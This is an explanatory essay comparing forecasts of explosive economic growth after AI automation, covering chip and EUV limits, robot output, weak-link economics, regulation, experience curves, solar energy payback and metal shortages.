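*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives chips a larger role. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) The essay argues that transistors have almost stopped shrinking and that newer processes need more EUV steps per wafer. The computing power that plants can make each year may then grow little faster than the number of EUV machines. The essay predicts a marked slowdown from about 2032, when data centres will be retiring old chips nearly as fast as they add new ones. One commenter objects that TSMC can avoid repeating its recent shortage of clean rooms, and that Google and Chinese firms are adding to the supply of AI chips. But more clean rooms wouldn't help much if EUV machines were the limit, and Google's chips come from plants that use the same machines.

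### Comparing the dates

The forecasts are easier to compare once it is clear when each one starts.

| Source | Starting point | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Full automation | Electricity output doubles | About 4 years later |
| Denain and Rivière | Surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027 | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | End of 2030 |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Self-improving AI in 2028 to 2032 | Automated industry matches human industry | 2034 to 2039 |
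| Cotra and Lee | Today | AI no longer needs people | Within 10 years (Cotra) or about 50 (Lee) |

Cotra and Lee use the strictest milestone, a self-sufficient AI population that could run its power plants, mine its raw materials, make its chips and keep growing even if all humans died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. An economy could grow very fast without reaching this milestone, since people could still do the jobs that machines found hardest.

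Lee's caution comes from watching other robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where sidewalk robots from the company Starship delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. The technology already worked, so he suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profits held them back.

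He expects humanoids to have the same trouble. Their hands are much less capable than human hands, and they may need frequent repairs. Durability greatly affects how many robots can be at work. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can keep only 10 million in service if each lasts a year, but 100 million if each lasts ten.

Cotra thinks that today's humanoids are held back more by their software than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quickly, and the current growth in production would be the start of the trend. Lee would start counting only when a robot has human abilities at a reasonable cost. He thinks it would then take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion robots. Even if output doubled every year from 16,000 in 2025, it would take almost 13 years to reach 100 million a year, so his forecast is not especially slow. Much of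 their disagreement is therefore about when to start counting and how much work robots would leave for people.

Lee and Cotra come closer to agreeing about AI-directed human labour. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, but Lee says it would take far more, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra also says that very capable AI systems might skip humanoids and develop small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee thinks this could take decades.

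*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* falls between the two. It forecasts that AI will be able to automate its own development between 2028 and 2032. These systems would think quickly but learn slowly, because learning a new skill would mean training another model for weeks or months. They would take two to three years to make robots generally useful. Industry would then need three to five years to convert to making robots, a guess based on the car industry and on how long AI companies took to expand chip production. After that, ten yearly doublings would make industry about 1,000 times larger between 2044 and 2050.

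The estimate of three to five years for the conversion is close to Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling of electricity, although the two use different methods. A commenter thinks the essay starts the conversion too late, because investors would pay for robot factories before robots were profitable, as they did with data centres. The author intends the schedule as an upper limit and gives a 50% chance that AI takes off by 2032, before most of this building has happened.

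The last step in the schedule is the weakest. The essay assumes that 1,000 times as much computing would make each cycle of AI development 1,000 times shorter, so a cycle that takes two months today would take less than an hour and a half. More chips let a company train more models at once and train each one faster, but some training steps must run in sequence, and experiments that depend on earlier results must wait for them.

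## Checking demand, remaining human work and regulation

A fully automated economy could probably grow fast even if people kept some of the work, consumed much of the output and regulated the rest. But any of these could add months to the time needed to create each new industry, and the serial claim allows only about four months for the whole process. Economists who forecast slow growth mostly expect people to remain essential to production for decades, while Binder starts his calculation after machines have replaced human workers.

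### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because rubber seals called O-rings leaked in the cold. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's model of how one poor part can ruin an otherwise excellent process. Charles Jones, who also devised the standard formula for research, calls such parts weak links. Weak links are tasks that production can't do without, so the scarcest one limits total output.

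Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only once machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats one of his examples. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

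Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks without limit and nothing else changed:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the present share of those tasks in GDP. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like flour and yeast in a bread recipe. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

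Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and automating all of it would raise output by about 19%. Both results assume that people still do the manual work and that those who lose their jobs don't take up other tasks.

In the full model, workers can move, and automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023 and that this share is shrinking by about 1.7% a year. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

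To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, that gap falls to almost zero.

The future rate is even less certain. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. But even in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, so the date when machines can do everything matters at least as much. Erdil and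 Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that if machines took over 1% of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end, because the last tasks would hold back all the others until they were automated.

### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder says that if machines learned to do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. If 100 workers had shared the tasks equally, five would already be doing the tasks machines can't do, and the other 95 could join them. For production to grow 20-fold, machines would also have to do 20 times as much of the other tasks.

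This works even if σ is 0, because the output of every task rises together. Easier substitution makes the possible gain larger. The table shows how far output could rise if people did 5% of tasks and machines did unlimited amounts of the rest. The last column uses a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu, which here gives 20^(1/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Workers stay in their old jobs | Freed workers take up the remaining tasks |
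|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.7 | About 1,100-fold | About 22,000-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a value of about 0.7. They cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily American firms replace workers with capital. That is different from substituting one task for another, so Jones and Tonetti's lower value may still be right. Binder's reply holds with either value, as long as the workers can move.

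That is a large assumption, because the freed workers would have to do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them. If only a quarter of the freed workers could, those tasks would have 5.75 times as many workers, and output could grow only 5.75-fold. An economy that doubled every 14 months would reach that limit in just under three years, whereas it would take five years to grow 20-fold. Some skills, such as maintaining the machines in a chip plant, also take a long time to learn.

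Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time workers become scarce. This is plausible where the obstacle is technical, but less so where people deliberately keep a task for humans. Erdil and Besiroglu think customers might insist on a person for 5 to 10% of tasks, much as chess fans pay to watch people even though computers play better. Much of this work, such as singing or babysitting, doesn't affect how fast factories can multiply.

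Human supervision of production would matter more. AI systems might be too unreliable to work alone, or people might not want to give them control. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise eightfold even if people kept doing a quarter of all tasks for these reasons and σ were only a third.

For a single new industry, the number of people available matters less than how long their work takes. Suppose human inspections and decisions take up a tenth of a 36-month generation. If machines did everything else instantly, the generation would still take 3.6 months. More inspectors could check more factories at the same time, but they wouldn't necessarily finish inspecting any one factory sooner.

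### Who would buy the output

Most of the output in the fast-growing economy Binder describes is machinery, materials and energy for other factories. Robot makers buy steel and steelworks buy robots, so production can grow for years without households buying more cars or furniture. But the owners still need a reason to keep investing instead of spending their wealth on themselves.

Reinvesting half of the output would still let the economy double every 20 months, and Binder points out that the supply of consumer goods and services would double just as fast. He sees plenty of room for more consumption, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without luxuries such as round-the-clock personal care. At one doubling every 20 months, output would grow tenfold in about five and a half years. Demand for familiar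 goods might then weaken, which would make new kinds of goods more attractive to investors.

People would also need money to buy these things. If robots did nearly all the work, most households would have to live on income from shares in the machines or on government payments. Binder warns that a state could ignore its people if it no longer needed them as taxpayers and soldiers.

Fast growth may not require unusually high investment. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising by more than 30% a year, which means doubling in about 2.6 years. They calculate that saving 20% of income, a normal rate by Western standards, could be enough. This assumes that replacing a worker costs $15,000 in chips and electricity, excluding the cost of robot bodies. If computing cost ten times as much, which they consider possible, the economy would have to save everything it produced.

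Binder expects the owners to invest more than half anyway, because they would be competing with one another. Suppose one country reinvests everything and doubles its industry every ten months, while an equally large rival reinvests half and doubles every 20. After 20 months, the first country's industry would be twice as large as the rival's. The rival's government would find that hard to accept if it feared the first country.

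Competition is less likely to have this effect on firms, since a firm that expands faster than demand for its products can lose money. Military rivalry would also direct much of the investment into weapons, power stations and other existing goods. Such rivalry can create new industries, as it did with plutonium production, but governments choose which ones.

A new industry finds buyers most easily when it makes equipment for the next one. In a chain of dependent industries, the builders of the second factory can order products from the first factory before it opens. Finding buyers for consumer goods is harder. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the time a product takes to find an audience as one reason invention is usually gradual. Robots could make 100,000 units of a new household machine in a year, but families would still have to decide they wanted one.

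### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, so the limits on its use would apply even to self-improving systems. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis have often failed in real use, and developers of self-driving cars faced far more unusual situations than they expected.

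In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI with electricity, which required factories to reorganise. He also notes that roughly 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that later effects will be gradual. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker says that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared yet. Binder thinks AI able to do any job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains. He adds that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years of adoption would make little difference.

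The comparison with electricity is also less worrying for new factories than for old ones, because a company that builds a plant for robots from the start doesn't have to reorganise an existing workforce around them. Erdil and Besiroglu allow that 30 to 40 years could pass between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation, but they still expect very fast growth at the end of it.

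Learning from use is a more serious problem for new industries because every new product requires it again. Second Thoughts compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took some 20 years to develop because each stage had to be tested on real roads. A new product might develop as quickly as AlphaZero did if it can be tested in a simulation that is as good as the real thing, but a machine that works among people or in bad weather is more like a Waymo car and needs testing in real conditions.

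### Permits, grid connections and product approvals

In the 2010s, full environmental reviews of large American projects took more than four years on average. Power plants that opened in the United States in 2023 typically took about five years to go from applying for a grid connection to opening, including construction. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and on a priority drug within six.

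A government in a hurry can be much faster. The same agency authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the companies applied. AI could also write applications and help officials check them within hours. But it couldn't shorten a legally required period for public objections, or a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

If three industries each depended on the one before and each had to wait six months for product approval, the approvals alone would take at least 18 months. Companies could apply for a factory permit while still designing the product, but a regulator can't judge whether the product is safe before anyone has tested it. Equipment for unmanned factories would usually face fewer such checks than drugs, aircraft or household robots. A chain of industries that made only this equipment would therefore have the best chance of keeping to four months per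 industry.

Moorhouse, introducing his interview with Binder, writes that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. This is easier to believe for goods that regulators already know. Companies building another steelworks can follow existing rules, but officials may have to write safety standards for a new kind of machine.

### Moving to permissive places

Binder accepts that regulation would slow automation but doubts regulation could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States banned them, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. A joint ban would have to cover every other country too, and any country that broke it could become far richer within a few years.

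Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its new industrial methods to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out, and the government eventually gave up the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble those on nuclear weapons, which have partly failed, more than those on nuclear power, because countries would gain so much by avoiding limits on AI.

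The English bans show how hard it is to keep a valuable technology in one country for decades, but they are weaker evidence about how fast it would spread. A method that took ten years to reach other countries would have spread quickly by the standards of the time, but ten years is 30 times as long as a four-month generation.

Some industries could also move more easily than others. A robot factory needs power, parts and a port, which many countries could supply. A chip plant needs EUV machines from ASML, so the Dutch government can block the plant by refusing an export licence, as it has done with China. Governments can also act quickly. Binder himself mentions that the United States put temporary export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

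Moving production doesn't help if the obstacle is permission to sell. A company that makes a drug in a permissive country still needs American approval to sell it to Americans. Binder's argument is much stronger for equipment that factories use where it is made.

Starting production takes time even in a country that welcomes the industry. Tesla's first Shanghai plant took about 15 months to go from approval to trial production. An industry that had to move after a refusal would almost certainly take longer than the four months available. Companies could avoid having to move by choosing a permissive country from the start, which would probably concentrate new industries in a few places.

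### Why Acemoglu expects so little

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, forecast in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. His estimate multiplies the share of tasks that firms will profitably hand over to AI within ten years, a little under 5%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 15%. The result is about 0.7% for the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, so the method's results depend heavily on the inputs chosen.

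Binder objects that Acemoglu's analysis essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for ten years. This is a fair criticism of the 5% figure, which depends on studies of early language models. But even if AI took over 95% of tasks, the same multiplication would give a one-off gain of only about 14%. The calculation measures savings on existing work and leaves out machines that build more machines.

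Leaving them out does little harm as long as people do nearly all the work, because there would soon be too few workers to run extra machines. Once machines can do everything, it is the most important omission. Acemoglu and the fast forecasters therefore differ in their assumption about how much of the work AI will do within the decade. His figure doesn't cover what would happen after full automation.

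### Comparing the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. The last column of the table instead covers whether the same problem would slow down each new industry in a chain.

| Objection | Chance of preventing explosive growth | Would it slow each new industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Yes, if each plant or product needs approval |
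| Shortages of land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Mainly if it needs scarce special machines |
| Automation takes decades | Unlikely | No, it delays the start of the chain |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | Unlikely | Yes, if people have to check each step |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | No |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Yes |
| People prefer human work | Very unlikely | Only in some consumer industries |
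| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | No, this is a reason for doubt, not a cause of delay |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | Probably not at first |

Erdil and Besiroglu still put the overall chance of explosive growth this century, if AI can do most or all human work, at only about even. Nine small risks can add up to a large one. For illustration, if each "unlikely" objection had a 12% chance of preventing explosive growth and each "very unlikely" one a 3% chance, and they were independent, the chance that none of them did would be 47%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the combined risk smaller than this calculation suggests.

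Their reason for dismissing the research objection doesn't apply to new industries. They point out that output could grow explosively through more AI workers and machines even if technology hardly improved, but a new industry can't start without research.

Their ratings also cover the rest of the century, so a problem that lasted 20 years wouldn't necessarily prevent explosive growth. For industries that follow one another within a year, it matters whether a delay happens once or every time. The first chapter of a later Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". That wait would postpone the whole chain, but industries could still follow one another quickly afterwards. If every new industry had to wait two months for approval, each would lose half of its four months.

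## Estimating how far better technology could speed up the loop

If robots become cheaper with experience at the rate typical of other goods, an automated economy that at first doubles every year could be doubling every three months after four and a half years. Solar power could in principle double even faster, in ten days to a month. Nobody has worked out a similar limit for chips or complex machines, which are more likely than solar power to delay a new industry.

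### Cheaper with every doubling

On an experience curve, if cumulative production has to double n times to halve the unit cost, the Nth unit costs

cost(N) = cost(1) · N^(−1/n)

With n at 3, each doubling lowers the cost by about 21%. With n at 10, it lowers the cost by only 7%.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought found no trustworthy data on the curve for robots, so they collected figures from other fields.

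| Field | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

ARK Invest gives no raw data for its figure. The rows for farming, the whole economy and Moore's law count doublings of research spending instead of production. Their values are the reciprocals of the returns to research, so the return of about 5 for chips becomes 0.2. Applying them to robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar find this roughly reasonable, because twice as many robots provide twice as many chances to collect data and run experiments.

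One estimate is that the stock of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same factories can produce twice as many.

Recent prices fit the middle of that range. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the cost of robots had been falling by 40% a year, and Denain and Rivière found that humanoid output was doubling twice a year. These figures imply that output doubles about 2.7 times for each halving of the cost. But prices from such small production runs are a poor guide to what robots will cost when factories make them by the million.

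Suppose it takes three doublings to halve the cost, and the stock of robots at first doubles once a year. The first three doublings take three years. The next three take six months each, so after four and a half years the stock starts doubling every three months. The table compares this with the two ends of the range.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Six-month doublings begin after | Three-month doublings begin after | Size of the stock by then |
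|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4 times the original |
| 3 | 3 years | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 5 | 5 years | 7.5 years | 1,024 times |

If the cost fell a little with every doubling instead of in steps, the middle case would reach three-month doublings after about 3.6 years. For the economy as a whole, these times are all counted from the point when it has enough machine tools and metal to double in a year. Reaching that point takes several years in Binder's model of the transition.

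### Where the curve could flatten

In the middle case, each set of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into six years. That is impossible, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

Better technology can speed up the loop only to a point, partly because robots contain metal, and making metal takes a minimum amount of energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum that chemistry allows, and Binder notes that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Titanium makers use far more than the minimum, but every attempt to replace their process has failed. Engineers can still use less metal in each robot, until the robot becomes too weak for its job.

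It is also unclear whether learning curves from human industry apply to such fast growth. In most of these industries, output grew over years or decades, so engineers had time to study failures and suppliers had time to invent better parts. This makes it hard to separate the effect of making more units from the effect of having more time. If cumulative production doubles in three months instead of ten years, engineers have a fortieth of the time to learn from each doubling. AI could analyse the results much faster, and robots could share what they learn. But if a bearing fails only after two years of use, engineers can't study that failure any sooner.

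Some past cost savings came from using less labour or moving to countries with lower wages. An automated economy will have already made those savings by the time it doubles in a year, so its costs may fall more slowly after that. Construction lags also weaken the effect of lower costs, because cheaper machines don't make a plant quicker to build.

Forethought argues that robots could go through many doublings before running out of energy. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powers humanoids that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as factories had made by 2025. By then the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours if it takes three doublings to halve the cost, or to a few days if it takes five.

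Counting from 100,000 robots greatly overstates the room for learning. Those robots would use 10 megawatts, while the world uses about 18 million, so most of the doublings in the billionfold growth would happen while humanoids were still a tiny part of industry. Steelworks and power stations have much less room to grow. On Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 330 times as much power as people use today, which is a little over eight doublings. In the middle case, these would cut the doubling time from 12 months to less than two. If it took five doublings to halve the cost, the doubling time would still be almost four months when the land ran out. An economy could grow further by doing more with each watt, but there is little room for this in making metals that already take close to the minimum energy to produce.

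Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a related weakness. If factories, machines or infrastructure get cheaper more slowly than robots do, they could limit how fast everything else grows. For example, suppose ten months of a one-year doubling time depend on equipment that gets cheaper at the usual rate, and two months depend on equipment that doesn't get cheaper at all. After six doublings, the economy would double every 4.5 months instead of every three.

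### How soon a power supply repays its energy

Experience curves are based on past industries, so they can't show how fast production could ever become. Binder has looked for a physical limit, starting with energy, which every industry needs.

If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. If all that energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day, doubling in about a week. An economy that depended on them for energy couldn't keep growing faster than that, even if everything except energy were free.

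With today's solar technology, this limit would be severe. Binder replaces the fossil fuels in the American input-output tables with electricity from large solar farms. The power industry then needs about 1.6 years to produce enough electricity to replace itself. By a similar measure, machine-tool makers need 29 days and steelworks need 19. The maximum growth rate of the whole economy falls from 1.15 a year to 0.48, so the economy doubles every 17 months at best, instead of every seven. In his August article, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one if an automated economy electrifies at today's costs.

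Better panels could remove this handicap, but they couldn't speed up growth much beyond that. If energy cost nothing, the growth rate would rise from 1.15 a year to about 1.5, and the economy would double every five and a half months. Making machine tools and steel would then take up most of that time.

### A solar farm made of film

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. As with other equipment, that durability matters little in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs a system to last one year.

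His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site, it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would pay back its energy in

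4,100,000 joules / 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds

or 1.2 days. The cables, the equipment that raises the voltage, the transmission line and the batteries all add to this. For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal when they charge and let the metal rust when they discharge.

| Distance to the users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the chemical minimum |
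|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

For long-distance transmission, batteries save more energy than they require. Without them, the line has to carry all the power during the day and needs about 2.5 times as much metal to keep losses down.

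Nobody has built such a system. Companies don't yet make this kind of double perovskite panel at scale, and researchers have run one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder also developed the design with help from the AI model Claude. But even if the 1,000 km system took ten times as much energy to build as he estimates, it would generate that much energy in about 104 days, compared with 1.6 years for today's technology.

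A system like this would be useful even in a slow-growing economy. Replacing it every year would use only about 3% of its electricity.

### Adding the factories

These payback times still leave out the energy used to build the factories that make the panels and cables. As with the cost of robot factories, this energy adds little when a smelter runs for decades but a lot in an economy that doubles every two weeks.

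Binder's formula for the maximum growth rate, g, becomes

g · (P + C·g) = 1

P is the payback time without the factories, which is 10.4 days for the 1,000 km system with storage. C measures how much energy is tied up in the factories. Each manufacturing step contributes to C the number of days it adds to P, multiplied by the number of days its plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. Aluminium smelting contributes the most, because it adds three days to P and a smelter must run for 16 days to reach that point. The contributions from all the steps add up to a C of 154.

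Solving the formula gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days instead of seven. Time spent processing materials and building the factories raises it to 16 days. The doubling time ranges from nine to 23 days across four designs, with and without storage and long lines. Moving materials between mines, smelters and factories also takes time, but even if every link in the supply chain adds as much as 12 days, Binder's shortest doubling times stay between about ten days and a month.

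The factories' building times are the most doubtful inputs. Claude estimated that robots could build most of the plants in two to three weeks and the hottest ones in up to five, because their linings crack if heated too fast. Tesla's battery plant in Shanghai took seven months, which was exceptionally quick by today's standards. If every plant took that long, Binder's model would give a doubling time of about five weeks, assuming that builders used the energy evenly over the seven months.

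### Chips and complex machines

The estimate for solar power works because the product is simple. Its parts are mostly plastic, metal and iron ore, so Binder can add up their weights and multiply by the energy it takes to make each kilogram. The same method is of little use for a computer chip, which weighs very little but takes thousands of steps to make. A lower limit for chips would have to include the time those steps take and the time to build the lithography machines, including their mirrors and light sources.

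No one has yet established a limit on how far better technology could speed up the loop. Binder thinks it plausible that robots, vehicles and chips would hold back growth more than energy does, but says they are harder to analyse from first principles. A slow process already constrains his own solar farm design. Silicon carbide would make the best switches for the farm's power converters, but its crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks, so he uses ordinary silicon and accepts a heavier converter. Engineers can't always find a substitute so easily, and they have none today for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography used in the newest chip plants.

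Doubling times of a few weeks are therefore a reasonable physical limit for solar power but not for a whole industrial economy. Rapidus's plan to process urgent wafers in 15 days suggests that many steps in chipmaking may be slow only because nobody has had a strong enough reason to speed them up. Nobody has made a similar estimate of how quickly a perfectly organised industry could build the lithography machine.

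A new industry also starts at the beginning of its own experience curve, however cheap robots and steel have become. Going from 100 units to 100,000 takes ten doublings of cumulative production, which in the middle case would cut the cost to about a tenth. These doublings happen during the ramp-up, while engineers are still finding out why products fail.

### Metals and fuels

Oil would probably run short first. People have used about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building an economy twice today's size would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels. Building one five times today's size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than is left. If the economy doubled every year, the shortage would come in just over two years unless builders switched to other fuels. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present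 size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

Solar power avoids most of these problems but needs other materials. The table gives the amounts for Binder's thin system. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so 100 terawatts is about two and a half doublings away, and 1,000 terawatts is almost six.

| Material | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) |
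|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |

Caesium and iodine run out first, but neither shortage looks decisive. Only the light-absorbing layers need caesium, and designs without it should be possible. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Tin and nickel are more worrying. If energy use grew in step with the stock of robots in the middle case, it would pass 1,000 terawatts at about the time three-month doublings began. By then, the system would have needed more tin and more nickel than today's reserves contain.

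Reserves are only the deposits that companies know about and can mine at a profit, so they aren't fixed. Arndt and Philibert (2025), writing for the French research institute IFRI, report that the world's copper reserves have grown steadily. They think fears of scarcity may be overstated, because better technology lets miners use poorer ores without much more energy. This is a good argument against the claim that metals will soon run out, but those reserves grew over decades, and an economy that doubled every three months would need new deposits much sooner.

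Copper is harder to supply than the table suggests, because buildings and machines need it as well as the solar farms. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling everything people have built means mining about as much again. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that the copper content of the poorest ore in use would have to fall to 0.37% for an economy twice today's size, 0.25% for five times and 0.15% for ten times. Halving the copper content doubles the rock that miners have to dig and crush for each tonne of copper, so at ten times today's size a tonne would take more than three times as much equipment.

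Extracting copper takes far more energy once the ore contains less than about 0.1% copper. In richer ores, copper forms separate mineral grains that miners can collect after crushing the rock, but in ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside other minerals, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium, which is plentiful, long before miners had to turn to ordinary rock. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

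Some metals lack good substitutes. Many electric motors use magnets containing dysprosium, which usually occurs in small amounts alongside other rare-earth metals. If demand for magnets rose five- or tenfold, companies might have to mine and process 50 to 100 tons of rare-earth material for each ton of dysprosium they wanted. The alternative is a magnet about a tenth as strong, which would make robots' joints heavier.

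None of this seems likely to stop the first few doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, according to Binder, so it could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much. A shortage of one special metal could still delay a new industry that had no substitute for it.

After enough doublings, waste heat also becomes a problem. In the introduction to its interview with Shulman, 80,000 Hours calls the Earth's ability to release waste heat the hardest physical limit to engineer around. This limit affects solar power less than nuclear power, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

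### Bacteria, flies and rats

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do, and Forethought uses them to estimate how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. Among bacteria, *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in a rich broth, and *Vibrio natriegens* grows roughly twice as fast, according to The Climate Biotech Podcast's *Enabling Tools for Non-Model Organisms with Henry Lee*.

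Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build a modern economy, so they also look at animals with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days in warm conditions, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If all of them survived, two flies would become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats double in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how quickly robots could double.

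However, these animals rely on plants. A fly lives on fruit and a rat on grain, so plants have already captured the energy and assembled most of the molecules these animals need. The rat would look much slower if we counted the months it takes to grow a field of wheat. Robots would have to do the equivalent work themselves by mining ore, smelting metal and building their own power supply.

Cyanobacteria and microalgae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight and simple chemicals. The fastest still double every couple of hours, according to Binder. That shows chemistry allows very fast copying from basic materials, but algae can't generate electricity for machines, support a building or send power across a country. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that nobody can give a fly arbitrary instructions. So biology shows that small, soft things can reproduce in hours or days, but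 it is much weaker evidence that a system able to make chips and steel could do the same.

### Smaller machines

There is also an engineering reason to expect small machines to work faster. Suppose a robot arm one metre long takes a day to handle its own weight in parts. An arm a thousandth of that size, with its tip moving at the same speed, makes 1,000 times as many motions a day because each motion is a thousandth as long. If the parts it handles shrink in proportion, it handles its own weight in about 86 seconds. A tonne of these small arms could therefore assemble 1,000 times as much in a day as a tonne of large ones.

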